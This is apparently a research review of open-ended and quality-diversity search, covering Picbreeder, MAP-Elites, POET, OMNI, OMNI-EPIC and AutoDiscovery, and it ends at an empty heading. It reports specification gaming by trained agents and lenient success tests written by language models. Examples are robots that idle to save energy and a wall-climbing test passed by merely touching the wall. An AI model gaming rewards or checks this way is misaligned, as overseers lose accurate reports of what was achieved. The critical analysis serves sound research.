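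Even the successful copies had more complicated networks than the originals. The crescent's original network had seven connections, and the re-evolved ones averaged 26. Woolley and Stanley think the scoring formula caused this, because it rewards fixing one part of the picture after another and never rewards getting the overall structure right first.

To check whether the matching formula was to blame for the poor results, Woolley and Stanley gave the program the correct network structure for the simplest picture, so that it had to tune only five connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a more accurate formula would have done even worse on the harder pictures. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a better skull detector would have given them lower scores.

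This is good evidence that resemblance to a finished thing can be a bad guide to making it, even when a short path exists. It is much weaker evidence that searching without a target is better, because nobody tried to reach the skull again without one. Woolley and Stanley call evolving the skull again from scratch "virtually impossible", even for a person. The visitors who first found it weren't looking for it. It was one of a great many pictures that people might have liked, and the researchers chose it afterwards. Reaching that particular picture again is much harder than finding any picture that people like.

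Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this, replying that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of good pictures and that no single picture matters much. That seems right, but their six targets don't measure that supply. The experiment also introduced a target at the same time as it replaced people, who notice symmetry or half a face, with a formula that compares pixels. Asking people to breed a given picture would have separated the effects of these changes. The only evidence on this is the informal observation that visitors who came to the site with a particular picture in mind were often frustrated.

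A method that aims at a target can still produce the skull. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the skull's Picbreeder network with an equivalent produced by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network towards a known answer. How well organised the resulting network is inside remains in dispute, and Woolley and Stanley also criticised the internal organisation of the bloated crescents.

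It is also unclear how much of Picbreeder's success came from its users' taste. Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing the human users with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. The models found new and recognisable images, but the examples shown are described in the caption as "cherry-picked", so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

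### Pass marks and mixed scores

A search that rewards only novelty can spend its time on useless behaviour, as the maze without walls showed. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley tried adding a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before it can reproduce. Candidates get no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, so the search can still explore freely among those that pass. POET, a system that generates its own obstacle courses, later used a minimal criterion too.

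Gomes and colleagues report that on two maze tasks, search with the criterion solved the maze more consistently than search by novelty or fitness alone (fitness is the field's usual name for a score that measures progress towards the goal). They also list its drawbacks. Someone has to know the task well enough to choose the criterion. If no early candidate meets it, the search is random until one does, so the programmer may have to breed a suitable starting candidate first. A criterion that is too strict wastes evaluations on offspring that fail it.

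In their own version, Gomes and colleagues raise the pass mark as the search goes on. It starts at the lowest possible score. In each generation, it moves a quarter of the way towards the population's median score if the median is higher, and otherwise stays the same. For example, if the mark is 0.2 and the median is 0.6, the new mark is 0.3. They compared this method with a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% fitness, with novelty alone, and with fitness alone.

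Five simulated robots had to share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. Fitness depended mostly on how many survived to the end and slightly on how much energy they had. A search guided by fitness alone came close to the maximum fitness in ten of 30 runs. In another ten, it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. In some of these ten, the robots learned to stand still until their batteries ran out, which saved energy and slightly raised the score.

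Novelty search did far better, with four or five robots consistently surviving. But its descriptor consisted of the number of survivors and their average energy, the same two quantities that made up the fitness score. The descriptor therefore contained information about the task, even though the search did not reward higher values. When Gomes and colleagues added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station, the results became significantly worse. The search found a great many combinations of speed and distance in which nearly all the robots died. Both mixed methods recovered most of the lost performance. With the original two features, they did about as well as novelty alone.

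So adding a little fitness helps protect against a badly chosen descriptor, and it seems to have little downside. Lehman and Stanley describe a similar result from Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who repeated their maze experiment in 2009. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, and novelty combined with fitness found solutions that were more exact.

Gomes and colleagues' other task shows more clearly why someone might want many solutions. Seven robots with short-range sensors had to gather in one place, and fitness measured how close they ended up to the centre of the group. The task wasn't deceptive, and the fitness search nearly always found a good solution, but it was much the same each time. The robots circled until they met and then stopped. Novelty search reached comparable scores and also found controllers that sent the robots to the walls first. This spreads the group out before it comes together,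 so a search that rewards closeness avoids it. Cockroaches also use walls to gather, but Gomes and colleagues could find no earlier report of evolved robots doing so. To recognise these controllers as good, the researchers still had to score every candidate with the fitness function.

### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites builds quality and difference into the archive itself. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as follows, using robot design as an example:

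1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The user then divides each feature into ranges, and every combination of ranges is a cell.
2. The program generates some random designs, measures them and puts each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design inside.
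4. It measures the copy's speed, height and weight.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell is occupied, the faster of the two stays.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time, and returns the whole grid.

A tall, heavy robot that moves at only 1 km/h gets a cell in the grid if no other tall, heavy robot has been found yet. A short, light robot that moves at 5 km/h is discarded if the short, light cell already holds one that moves at 6 km/h. Speed determines which robot stays in a cell but plays no part in choosing parents, so the 1 km/h robot is as likely to have offspring as the fastest robot in the grid.

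The grid also lets a user study a property without specifying how much of it is good. Earlier work by Clune and others had evolved soft robots out of several materials, including a stiff one like bone, but the evolved robots hardly ever used the bone. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots filled with it. If the amount of bone is a feature of the grid, the algorithm searches for the best robot at every level of bone, and the user can see how bone affects performance.

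Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and output whether both halves contain a certain kind of pattern. Performance was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible inputs. The features were the total cost of a network's connections and how far the network divided into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and its predecessor, novelty search with local competition, which rewards a candidate for being new and for outperforming its 15 nearest neighbours. They ran each method 20 times, with the same number of evaluations for each.

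MAP-Elites won on all four of their measures. Three of these concern how many cells a method fills or how good the networks in them are, which is what MAP-Elites is designed to improve. The fourth is more telling because it is based only on the best network from each run, and MAP-Elites still beat an algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune found this surprising and attribute it to the problem being deceptive. They also traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen networks in the grid and found that the lineages passed through many distant cells, much as the skull's had on Picbreeder. They call the paper a preliminary draft with data "subject to change", so the exact margins shouldn't be given much weight. Random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition, and they have no explanation for this.

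Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations to fill its grid. They propose reducing that number by using what the best solutions in the grid have in common, since designs that behave very differently can still have similar genomes.

The quality of the grid also depends on how well performance is measured. Researchers often summarise a run by its QD-score, which rises with both the number of filled cells and the performance of the solutions in them. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) describes a search for varied pictures of "Elon Musk with short hair", scored by CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture fits a caption. Several pictures from the middle of the run looked better than those in the final collection, but the program had replaced them with pictures that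 CLIP rated higher. The problem was worse in a plain search for the highest CLIP score, which gradually drifted towards unrealistic images.

Go-Explore, the basis of *Intelligent Go-Explore*, uses a similar archive for games. It sorts game situations into cells and stores a way of getting to each one. It then returns to stored situations and explores from there, often with random moves. It adds any situation in a new cell to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell if it finds one with a higher game score, or the same score in fewer moves. Returning first matters in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to survive several hazards before scoring anything, and a program that starts from the beginning each time mostly dies on the way. The archive keeps unrewarded situations that a player seeking only points would abandon, but Go-Explore still uses the game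 score to choose between routes and to measure the final result.

### When a language model does the measuring

MAP-Elites needs a number for quality and a number for each feature, but nobody has a formula for calculating these for a poem or a business idea. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to supply both. A model rewrites stored pieces of creative text, rates the quality of each new piece, and judges features such as tone or genre, which determine its cell. The rest of the loop is ordinary MAP-Elites. QDAIF used far weaker models than those of 2026, but later systems follow the same plan. AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, also has a language model write new candidates from an archive, but an automatic test scores them.

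The most recent example, *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), is a recommender that starts from a fixed pool of items, such as 6,332 American companies that Disney might buy. The possible reasons for choosing an item are unlimited, so the system collects pairs of an item and a reason. In each round, a selection rule picks an item by combining an estimate of its quality, learned from earlier scores, with a bonus for being unlike the items already covered. Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes a reason, with three stored reasons as examples to adapt or combine, and GPT-5.6 scores the result from 0 to 10. Ishida and colleagues chose a judge from a different company so that it would not favour text from its own model family.

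The archive has no fixed cells. GPT-5.6 compares each new pair with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and judges whether it is novel. If it is, the pair enters the archive regardless of its quality. If not, the judge compares it with its single nearest neighbour, without knowing which of the two is new, and the archive keeps only the winner. Nearness is measured using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

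Ishida and colleagues ran each setting five times, with 1,000 evaluations per run. For Disney, with Sonnet 5 as the writer, the full system ended with 214 recommendations that averaged 2.91 out of 10. A stripped-down version, which picked companies at random and wrote each reason without examples, ended with 85 that averaged 2.40. By the judge's scores, the extra components helped, but most of the full system's recommendations for Disney were still poor. Scores were higher for other tasks, around 5 to 6 for research papers and 7 for customers who might buy a 3D printer.

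In one domain, Ishida and colleagues took the quality scores from people, using the stars that two readers on the book site Goodreads had given to children's books. The full system had no consistent advantage in quality there, and the averages across all versions and both writers lay between 4.08 and 4.19 stars. This doesn't quite refute the gains seen elsewhere, because the stars rate the book and a better reason can't raise them. One reader had also rated only 1,117 books, and since the system never picks a book twice, every version used about nine tenths of them, which left little room for better selection. Still, the clear gains in quality rest on GPT-5.6's opinion, which wasn't compared with real outcomes such as the purchase of a company or the sale of a printer.

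Ishida and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of entries. Diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, although the archive kept growing until the end of the run. They think the likely reason is how entries are admitted. The judge checks whether a new entry differs from its three closest neighbours, but no rule sets a minimum distance from them. A new entry can therefore be admitted in a region that the archive already spans.

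The average is also insensitive to that kind of growth. If 100 houses are spaced evenly along a ten-kilometre road, the average distance between two of them is about 3.4 km. With 500 houses on the same road, it is about 3.3 km. Only building beyond the ends of the road would raise it much.

So the flat curve could mean that the later entries are real alternatives that lie between earlier ones, as a useful new reason for buying a games studio might, or that they are old ideas in new words that the judge let through. No final archive from the full system contained the same item twice, so the later entries at least concern different companies or papers. The average can't show whether the reasons also differ, and GPT-5.6 makes that judgment in the system.

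## Experiments in which the system invents its own tasks

Novelty search and MAP-Elites look for many solutions to a problem somebody has set. Once they have found most of the useful ways to cross a maze or build a robot, they have little left to find, however good their measure of novelty is. Several later systems therefore invent the problems as well, so that they have harder ones to try as they gain new skills.

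### Obstacle courses and walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved two-dimensional obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged robots that could cross them. A small neural network controls each robot's hips and knees, using ten distance measurements to the terrain and 14 readings from the robot's own body. The robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when a robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

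Five features describe each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with a single pair, a flat course and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. Each walker trains on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
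2. At intervals, the program picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and alters them, for example by widening the gaps. Each new course gets a copy of its parent's walker.
3. The program discards a new course if the copied walker scores below 50 or above 300 on it. This is POET's minimal criterion, which removes courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from. Among the rest, the program favours those that differ most from earlier courses.
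4. The program regularly tries every walker on every other course. If a visitor beats the resident walker, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
5. When there are too many courses (more than 20 in the main runs), the oldest ones leave.

The lower limit of 50 points is far below the 230 needed to solve a course, so POET keeps courses that no walker can finish yet. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, evolved mazes alongside maze solvers but kept only mazes that some solver could already finish, so it discarded slightly harder mazes that a solver could have learned with a little practice.

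Step 4 lets a skill learned on one course help on another. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without standing up. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand and jump after several hundred iterations of training. At iteration 1,175, POET tested the upright walker on the flat course, where it beat the shuffling one. After further training it reached 349 points. Wang and colleagues also trained the original shuffler on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfer switched off. It never stood up and reached only 309 points.

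### Training directly on the hardest courses

To find out whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. They used the same training algorithm and made five attempts per course. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far short of 230. The walkers learned to go forward until they met a serious obstacle and then stand still, because they lost 100 points for falling but none for standing.

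In a second comparison, the walker trained on an ordinary curriculum. It started on flat ground, and whenever it did well enough, the program moved some of the obstacles one step closer to those of the target course. This often worked for the easier targets but consistently failed on the harder ones, such as courses that combined high stumps with wide gaps and very rough ground.

Both comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. Neither tested whether POET could solve a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot guarantee reaching a particular preconceived target". Picbreeder's skull raised the same problem. The gradual curriculum also received only as much computing as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors, excluding the rest of the population. The experiment therefore shows that direct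 training can fail on courses that a roundabout path can solve, but not whether POET would solve a particular course that someone needed to cross.

Comparing POET with and without transfer is a fairer test, because neither version has a target. All three runs with transfer solved courses at every level of difficulty, while three runs without it solved none in the hardest class. In each run with transfer, the program checked about 19,000 times whether an agent from another course should replace a course's current agent, and replaced it about half the time.

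POET has no final goal. Each walker trains towards a fixed score on its current course, but the choice of courses is open-ended.

### Novelty without a list of features

The first version of POET compared courses by their stumps, gaps and roughness, so it could detect only the kinds of novelty its programmers had listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead compares courses according to which walkers do well on them.

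Suppose three walkers cross a flat course, and A scores highest, followed by B and C. The program turns these ranks into the numbers 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If a slightly bumpier course produces the same order, it gets the same numbers, so its distance from the flat course is zero. Suppose also that walker C holds one leg in the air, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. A course with high stumps might reverse the order, giving A, B and C the numbers −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. The real system ranks every current and archived walker, and a course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses. Before ranking, the program caps very high and very low scores so that differences among clear failures or among clear successes don't count.

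This measure filters out some trivial variation, because a change that affects every walker equally adds nothing to the score. But any change that reorders the walkers does count, whether or not a person would care about it. On the original obstacles, the new measure also needed 82% more computation than the hand-written one to reach the same variety and difficulty. Its advantage is that it works on courses for which nobody has a list of features. In Enhanced POET, a small network sets the height of the ground at each point, much as Picbreeder's networks set the shade of each pixel. The results include jagged terrain that a few numbers for stumps and gaps couldn't describe.

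Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter. An agent from another course must now beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. Replacements fell from 50% to 22% of checks, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were due to luck. POET then solved equally hard and varied courses with about 80% of the computation it had used before.

A search with no goal also needs a measure of whether it is still making progress. Wang and colleagues proposed counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far, and that the system later solved. They call this count the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. In five runs of each version, the count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the count for Enhanced POET was still rising at 60,000, though a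 little more slowly in the second half. The comparison changed both the algorithm and the type of terrain. The researchers attribute the original's stagnation to its limited stock of obstacles, which is plausible, but running the old algorithm on the new terrain would have tested this better.

They repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 courses. From the early, middle and late parts of each of five runs, they chose the solved course on which the first walker had scored lowest. They tried two training algorithms, each used directly and with a curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2%. These methods solved early courses and some of the middle ones. Direct training solved none of the late ones. The targets again came from POET's own successes, but because a second algorithm also failed, the earlier result is less likely to have been peculiar to the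 first.

The walkers from these runs were specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 solved courses on one another's courses and found none that could cross most of them. Walkers from late courses often failed on early ones. A rising ANNECS count therefore means that the collection as a whole can do more, though any single walker may have lost the ability to cross easier ground. The researchers also expect the count to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can cross only so many kinds of terrain.

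### Why learnable tasks are not enough

POET's minimal criterion keeps tasks of about the right difficulty, and a curriculum that favours tasks with high learning progress does the same thing more precisely. Zhang and colleagues measure learning progress as

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Here p_recent is a running average of the agent's success rate on the task, adjusted for how often random actions would succeed. Averaging it again gives p_gradual, which follows the same changes with a delay. If the agent always fails or always succeeds, the two are equal and LP is zero. The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates, where the agent sees few successes to learn from. LP is 0.19 when the two averages are 20% and 10%, but only 0.015 when they are 90% and 80%. Because LP measures only the size of the change, not its direction, the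 agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

This works well for avoiding impossible tasks, but not trivial ones like the endless silverware arrangements. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can then learn to collect two, then three, then four, and may never make a pickaxe.

OMNI keeps the learning-progress weights but multiplies the weight of any task that a language model labels boring by 0.001, so the agent practises it a thousandth as often as an interesting task with equal learning progress. To sort the tasks, the program puts the one with the highest success rate in the interesting group. It then prompts the model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that one, and removes them. It repeats this with the remaining tasks until it has sorted them all. For example, once "collect wood" is in the interesting group, the model labels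 the tasks of collecting two to ten pieces of wood boring, and the next task to enter the group might be "place table".

### How much OMNI's judge added

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with GPT-3 as the judge. They labelled 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting a diamond or making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the first 15 in larger numbers, and 1,023 extremely hard ones, which were placeholders that the agent always failed. The second test used GPT-4 as the judge and took place in BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where an agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The table gives the median of ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

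| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, tasks learned (of 105 possible) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Uniform sampling was bound to do badly in Crafter, because about 91% of its practice was on impossible tasks. OMNI's large lead over learning progress is more informative. OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because an agent that can gather materials for an iron pickaxe can also collect three pieces of wood. In BabyAI, all three methods had average success rates below 1%.

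Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle, a hand-written rule that gave full weight to the tasks they considered interesting and 0.001 to the rest. The interesting tasks were the 15 original tasks in Crafter and the tasks with a single instruction in BabyAI. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both.

It is less clear that the model did so by using knowledge of what people find interesting. The researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and in Crafter the boring ones differed from these only by a number. Their prompt for GPT-3 also contained three worked examples. In one, the agent could already collect wood, and the answers marked collecting one, two or three pieces as uninteresting. The prompt for BabyAI similarly stated that recombinations of known instructions were uninteresting. So the prompts gave the models the rule they were supposed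 to apply. The experiment is good evidence that removing near-duplicates helps an agent learn, but it hardly tests whether a model can pick out a worthwhile task that nobody has labelled.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler way to remove the numerical repeats, which grouped tasks by the similarity of their embeddings and treated tasks in the same group as boring. It did as well as GPT-3. They then added tasks that joined two of the original 15, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and labelled these boring too. GPT-3 did significantly better than the embeddings on this larger set. With GPT-3, the agent learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 using learning progress alone. They suggest that embeddings make "collect wood and stone" appear newer than "collect coal" because the sentence is longer, although an agent that can already collect wood and stone learns little from collecting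 both. Recognising this takes some reasoning about what the agent can already do, so this result is better evidence for using a language model than the main experiment is.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms for existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled the synonyms boring, as most people would, but the agent knew no English and had to learn each wording separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks in this setting, about the same as the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle, which treated the synonyms as interesting, learned 389. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent didn't know the words meant the same thing, OMNI rose to 393. Although GPT-3's labels looked sensible, the researchers could find and fix the problem because the game counted how many tasks the agent could do.

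All of these tasks had a reward written in code, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 played no part in determining whether the agent had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 both propose new tasks in a simulated kitchen and write the conditions for completing them. The agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%, compared with two for learning progress on randomly generated tasks and none for uniform sampling. This gap is probably due in part to differences in task difficulty. The random tasks could require up to ten kitchen states in sequence, while GPT-4's suggestions included tasks as simple as finding the coffee machine.

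The conditions GPT-4 wrote in code were also looser than its task descriptions. For "Slice the potato with the knife", the code required the potato to be in the agent's view, then the knife, and then the potato to be sliced, but it didn't require the agent to pick up the knife.

Zhang and colleagues expect the language model that judges interestingness to fail if a program optimises against it, for example by training a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting. They suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback. Their experiments involved little optimisation of this kind, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 only sorted or suggested tasks and the agent received no reward for high ratings from them.

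### When a model writes the world and the test

OMNI-EPIC gives the models more control, because they write the simulated world and the reward as well as the task. Claude 3 Opus writes each task and its program after reading up to five solved and five failed tasks that resemble one another, and can try up to five times to repair a program that crashes. GPT-4o then judges whether the task is interesting compared with the ten most similar ones in the archive. The robot, modelled on R2-D2, can drive, turn and jump, and it starts each task with the skills it learned on the most similar task it has solved.

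The program also contains a success test. Faldor and colleagues keep it separate from the reward because the reward has to guide learning, for instance by increasing with each metre the robot covers, while the test only has to check the outcome. They argue that the test is also harder to exploit because the robot doesn't train on it.

In the run described in most detail, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. The tasks built on each other. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model generated a bridge with both, which the robot also crossed. When the robot failed on a field of obstacles, the model generated one with fewer obstacles.

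Faldor and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Over five runs of 25 tasks, the median success rate was 63% when the robot started from earlier skills and 37% when it started from scratch. When they showed the model randomly chosen tasks instead of similar ones, the robot learned five tasks. When they showed it no failures, the robot learned seven, and the model kept proposing tasks the robot had already failed. When they asked for interesting tasks without mentioning learnability, the robot learned none. The last three figures each appear to come from a single run, so the exact numbers mean little. But the zero suggests that asking only for interesting tasks produces ones too ambitious to learn from, which is the opposite of the problem with using learning progress alone.

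To measure the effect of the archive and of the interest judge, the researchers removed each in turn and had the system generate tasks without training a robot, assuming that every task would succeed. They converted each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced it to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. The full system filled the most. This is weak evidence because each version had only three runs. If two versions were identical, all three runs of a given one would still beat all three runs of the other one time in 20. The measure also relies entirely on text, which could differ a good deal from the world it described.

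In one task from such a run, the robot had to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and placing them in the right bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. The robot has no hands, and the prompt included an instruction not to suggest picking things up. In the code, a brick counts as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when the brick touches a bin, which is a solid block. The excavator is described as swinging its arm through a half circle, but it is simulated as a ball that travels around a full circle. The task description is imaginative and would count towards diversity, but the simulation lacks much of what makes the task interesting.

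For runs with training, Faldor and colleagues extended the ANNECS count by also requiring a language model to rate each solved task as interesting. The full system scored highest on this count over five runs, but the count is partly circular because the system already uses a model to request and select interesting tasks. It also scored highest on the original count, which doesn't depend on a model's rating of interest. The full system's two counts were identical, so the extra requirement never excluded any of its solved tasks. The requirement is easy to meet because GPT-4o's prompt accepts a task that satisfies any one of five conditions, such as being new, useful, or fun to watch.

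Both counts rely on the success tests being right. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and decide whether it had completed its task, and they agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. They judged only completion, so the study has no human ratings of how interesting the tasks were. In the run described above, the tests counted 16 of the 22 attempted tasks as successes, which is also 72.7%. A viewer who called every attempt a success would therefore have agreed with the tests equally often on those tasks. The match may be a coincidence, but the agreement rate alone can't show that the tests distinguish success from failure. Some of the disagreements could also be the viewers' mistakes, since each response took less than a minute.

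Some tests in the published code are clearly too lenient. One task asks the robot to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The test passes if any part of the robot touches any part of the wall, so driving into it is enough. Keeping the test separate from the reward doesn't help, because the reward also gives the robot a bonus for touching the wall. Claude 3 Opus wrote both from the same description. In another task, the robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes, but the test passes if a single domino is falling.

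Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which would probably write better tests. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model judge pictures of each attempt, but found it too inaccurate to use. A more capable model would make fewer of these mistakes, but there would still be nobody outside the system to notice the rest.

Checking whether a task is interesting does not prevent such errors, because GPT-4o judges the task before the robot has attempted it. Climbing a wall with the help of a box is a good task, but if the robot drives into the wall and is wrongly passed, the archive lists the climb as solved. The model that proposes new tasks is given this list, and the robot may start its next task with the skills it supposedly learned from the climb. The next task could then be a jump from one wall to another, even though the robot has never left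 the ground.

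## Experiments that reward surprising findings in data

When a language model writes both a simulated world and its test, a mistake in one can easily recur in the other. Real measurements offer some protection, because people collected them independently of the model and its guesses about them can turn out wrong. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses wrong guesses to guide a search. The system starts with a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data, code tests it, and the search earns a reward if the result reverses the model's judgment of whether the hypothesis is true.

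Agarwal and colleagues chose to reward surprise because they saw problems with rewarding variety or interest. They argue that variety isn't enough, since the space of possible hypotheses is vast and much of it may hold no discoveries. Ratings of interest, which OMNI relies on, are subjective, and even scientists often disagree about them. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Shi and Evans, who reported in 2023 that improbable research tends to have more impact.

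### Turning a changed answer into a reward

AutoDiscovery takes each hypothesis through four steps:

1. The model suggests an analysis of the data, and then a hypothesis that predicts how the analysis will come out.
2. The program asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results.
3. The model writes code for the analysis and the program runs it. Further calls to the model interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.
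4. The program asks the model the same question n more times, now with the results included.

Let k₁ be the number of "true" answers before the test and k₂ the number after it. The program converts them into two probability distributions:

- Before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)
- After: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Beta(a, b) is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which here are the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, for which Agarwal and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

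BS = ∫ p_after(θ) × ln[p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

This is zero if the curves are identical, and large if the second puts most of its weight where the first had little. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the program queries the model ten times before the test and ten times after. The model returns "true" eight times before and once after, so Beta(9, 3) becomes Beta(10, 12). The mean falls from 0.75 to about 0.45, and the surprise is about 2.43 nats. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, the finding counts as surprising and the search receives a reward of 1. If the mean had stayed above 0.5, the reward would have been 0, however large the distance between the curves.

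This rule has odd effects, as two more cases with ten answers each show:

| "True" answers before and after | Mean before and after | Surprise (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 1 | 0.75, 0.45 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 6, then 3 | 0.58, 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10, then 1 | 0.92, 0.55 | 4.71 | 0 |

In the last case, the model's answers reverse almost completely, but the search gets no reward. The "after" curve pools both sets of answers with equal weight, so it takes ten answers of "false" to cancel ten answers of "true". If the model was nearly undecided to begin with, a small shift is enough for the full reward.

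The size of the surprise also depends on how many answers the program collects from the model. The main experiments used 30 each time. With the same proportions as in the first row, 24 "true" answers and then 3, the surprise is about 7.6 nats instead of 2.43. The larger figure doesn't reflect more evidence, because the dataset is the same and all 30 answers come from one model and concern one printout.

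Agarwal and colleagues defend the pooling with a small test. GPT-4o initially gave the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan a mean of 0.96. After they showed it 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements, its new answers averaged 0.51, which no longer reflected its earlier estimate. Pooling them with the earlier answers gives 0.74, which seems more sensible when the evidence is evenly balanced. However, pooling gives the new results the same weight as the earlier answers, whether the dataset has 80 rows or 80,000.

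A revision in February 2026 fixed some of this. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. Users can set the weight of the evidence, and the reward grows with the change in the mean instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The 2025 experiments used the older rule.

### Growing a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery stores its hypotheses in a tree. Each new one grows out of an earlier one, and the model sees the chain of experiments that led to it. To decide which branch to extend, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from Go programs, which gives each branch this score:

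score = (surprising finds in the branch / visits to the branch) + C × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has had 25 visits and C is 1. A branch with 8 surprising finds in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97. A branch with 1 surprising find in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the program tries the second branch next. The program also limits how many children a hypothesis can have until it has visited that hypothesis more often.

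Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets, on subjects such as fish evolution, mortgages and Alzheimer's disease, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four other ways of spending the same budget:

- proposing every hypothesis independently
- building one long chain of hypotheses
- a greedy tree search, which sets C to zero
- a beam search, which keeps only the eight best candidates at each level

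AutoDiscovery produced 5–29% more surprising finds than these rivals and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets.

The full search's lead may come largely from avoiding repetition. Agarwal and colleagues merged duplicate hypotheses before counting, and the number of distinct hypotheses varied across methods in nearly the same way as the number of surprising ones. When they replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini, the greedy search did as well as the full one, which they attribute to o4-mini proposing fewer duplicates. The greedy and beam searches also used the surprise reward, so comparing them with the full search mainly tests how best to use that reward. The comparison can't show whether the findings are valuable, because the count of surprising hypotheses measures only changes in the model's answers.

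Surprising findings are also fairly easy to produce. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a conventional program that runs simple statistics on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes, with no reward to guide it. They then had a model translate the output into hypotheses and removed the duplicates, which left an average of 109 surprising findings. They describe these as shallower than AutoDiscovery's.

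### What people found surprising and interesting

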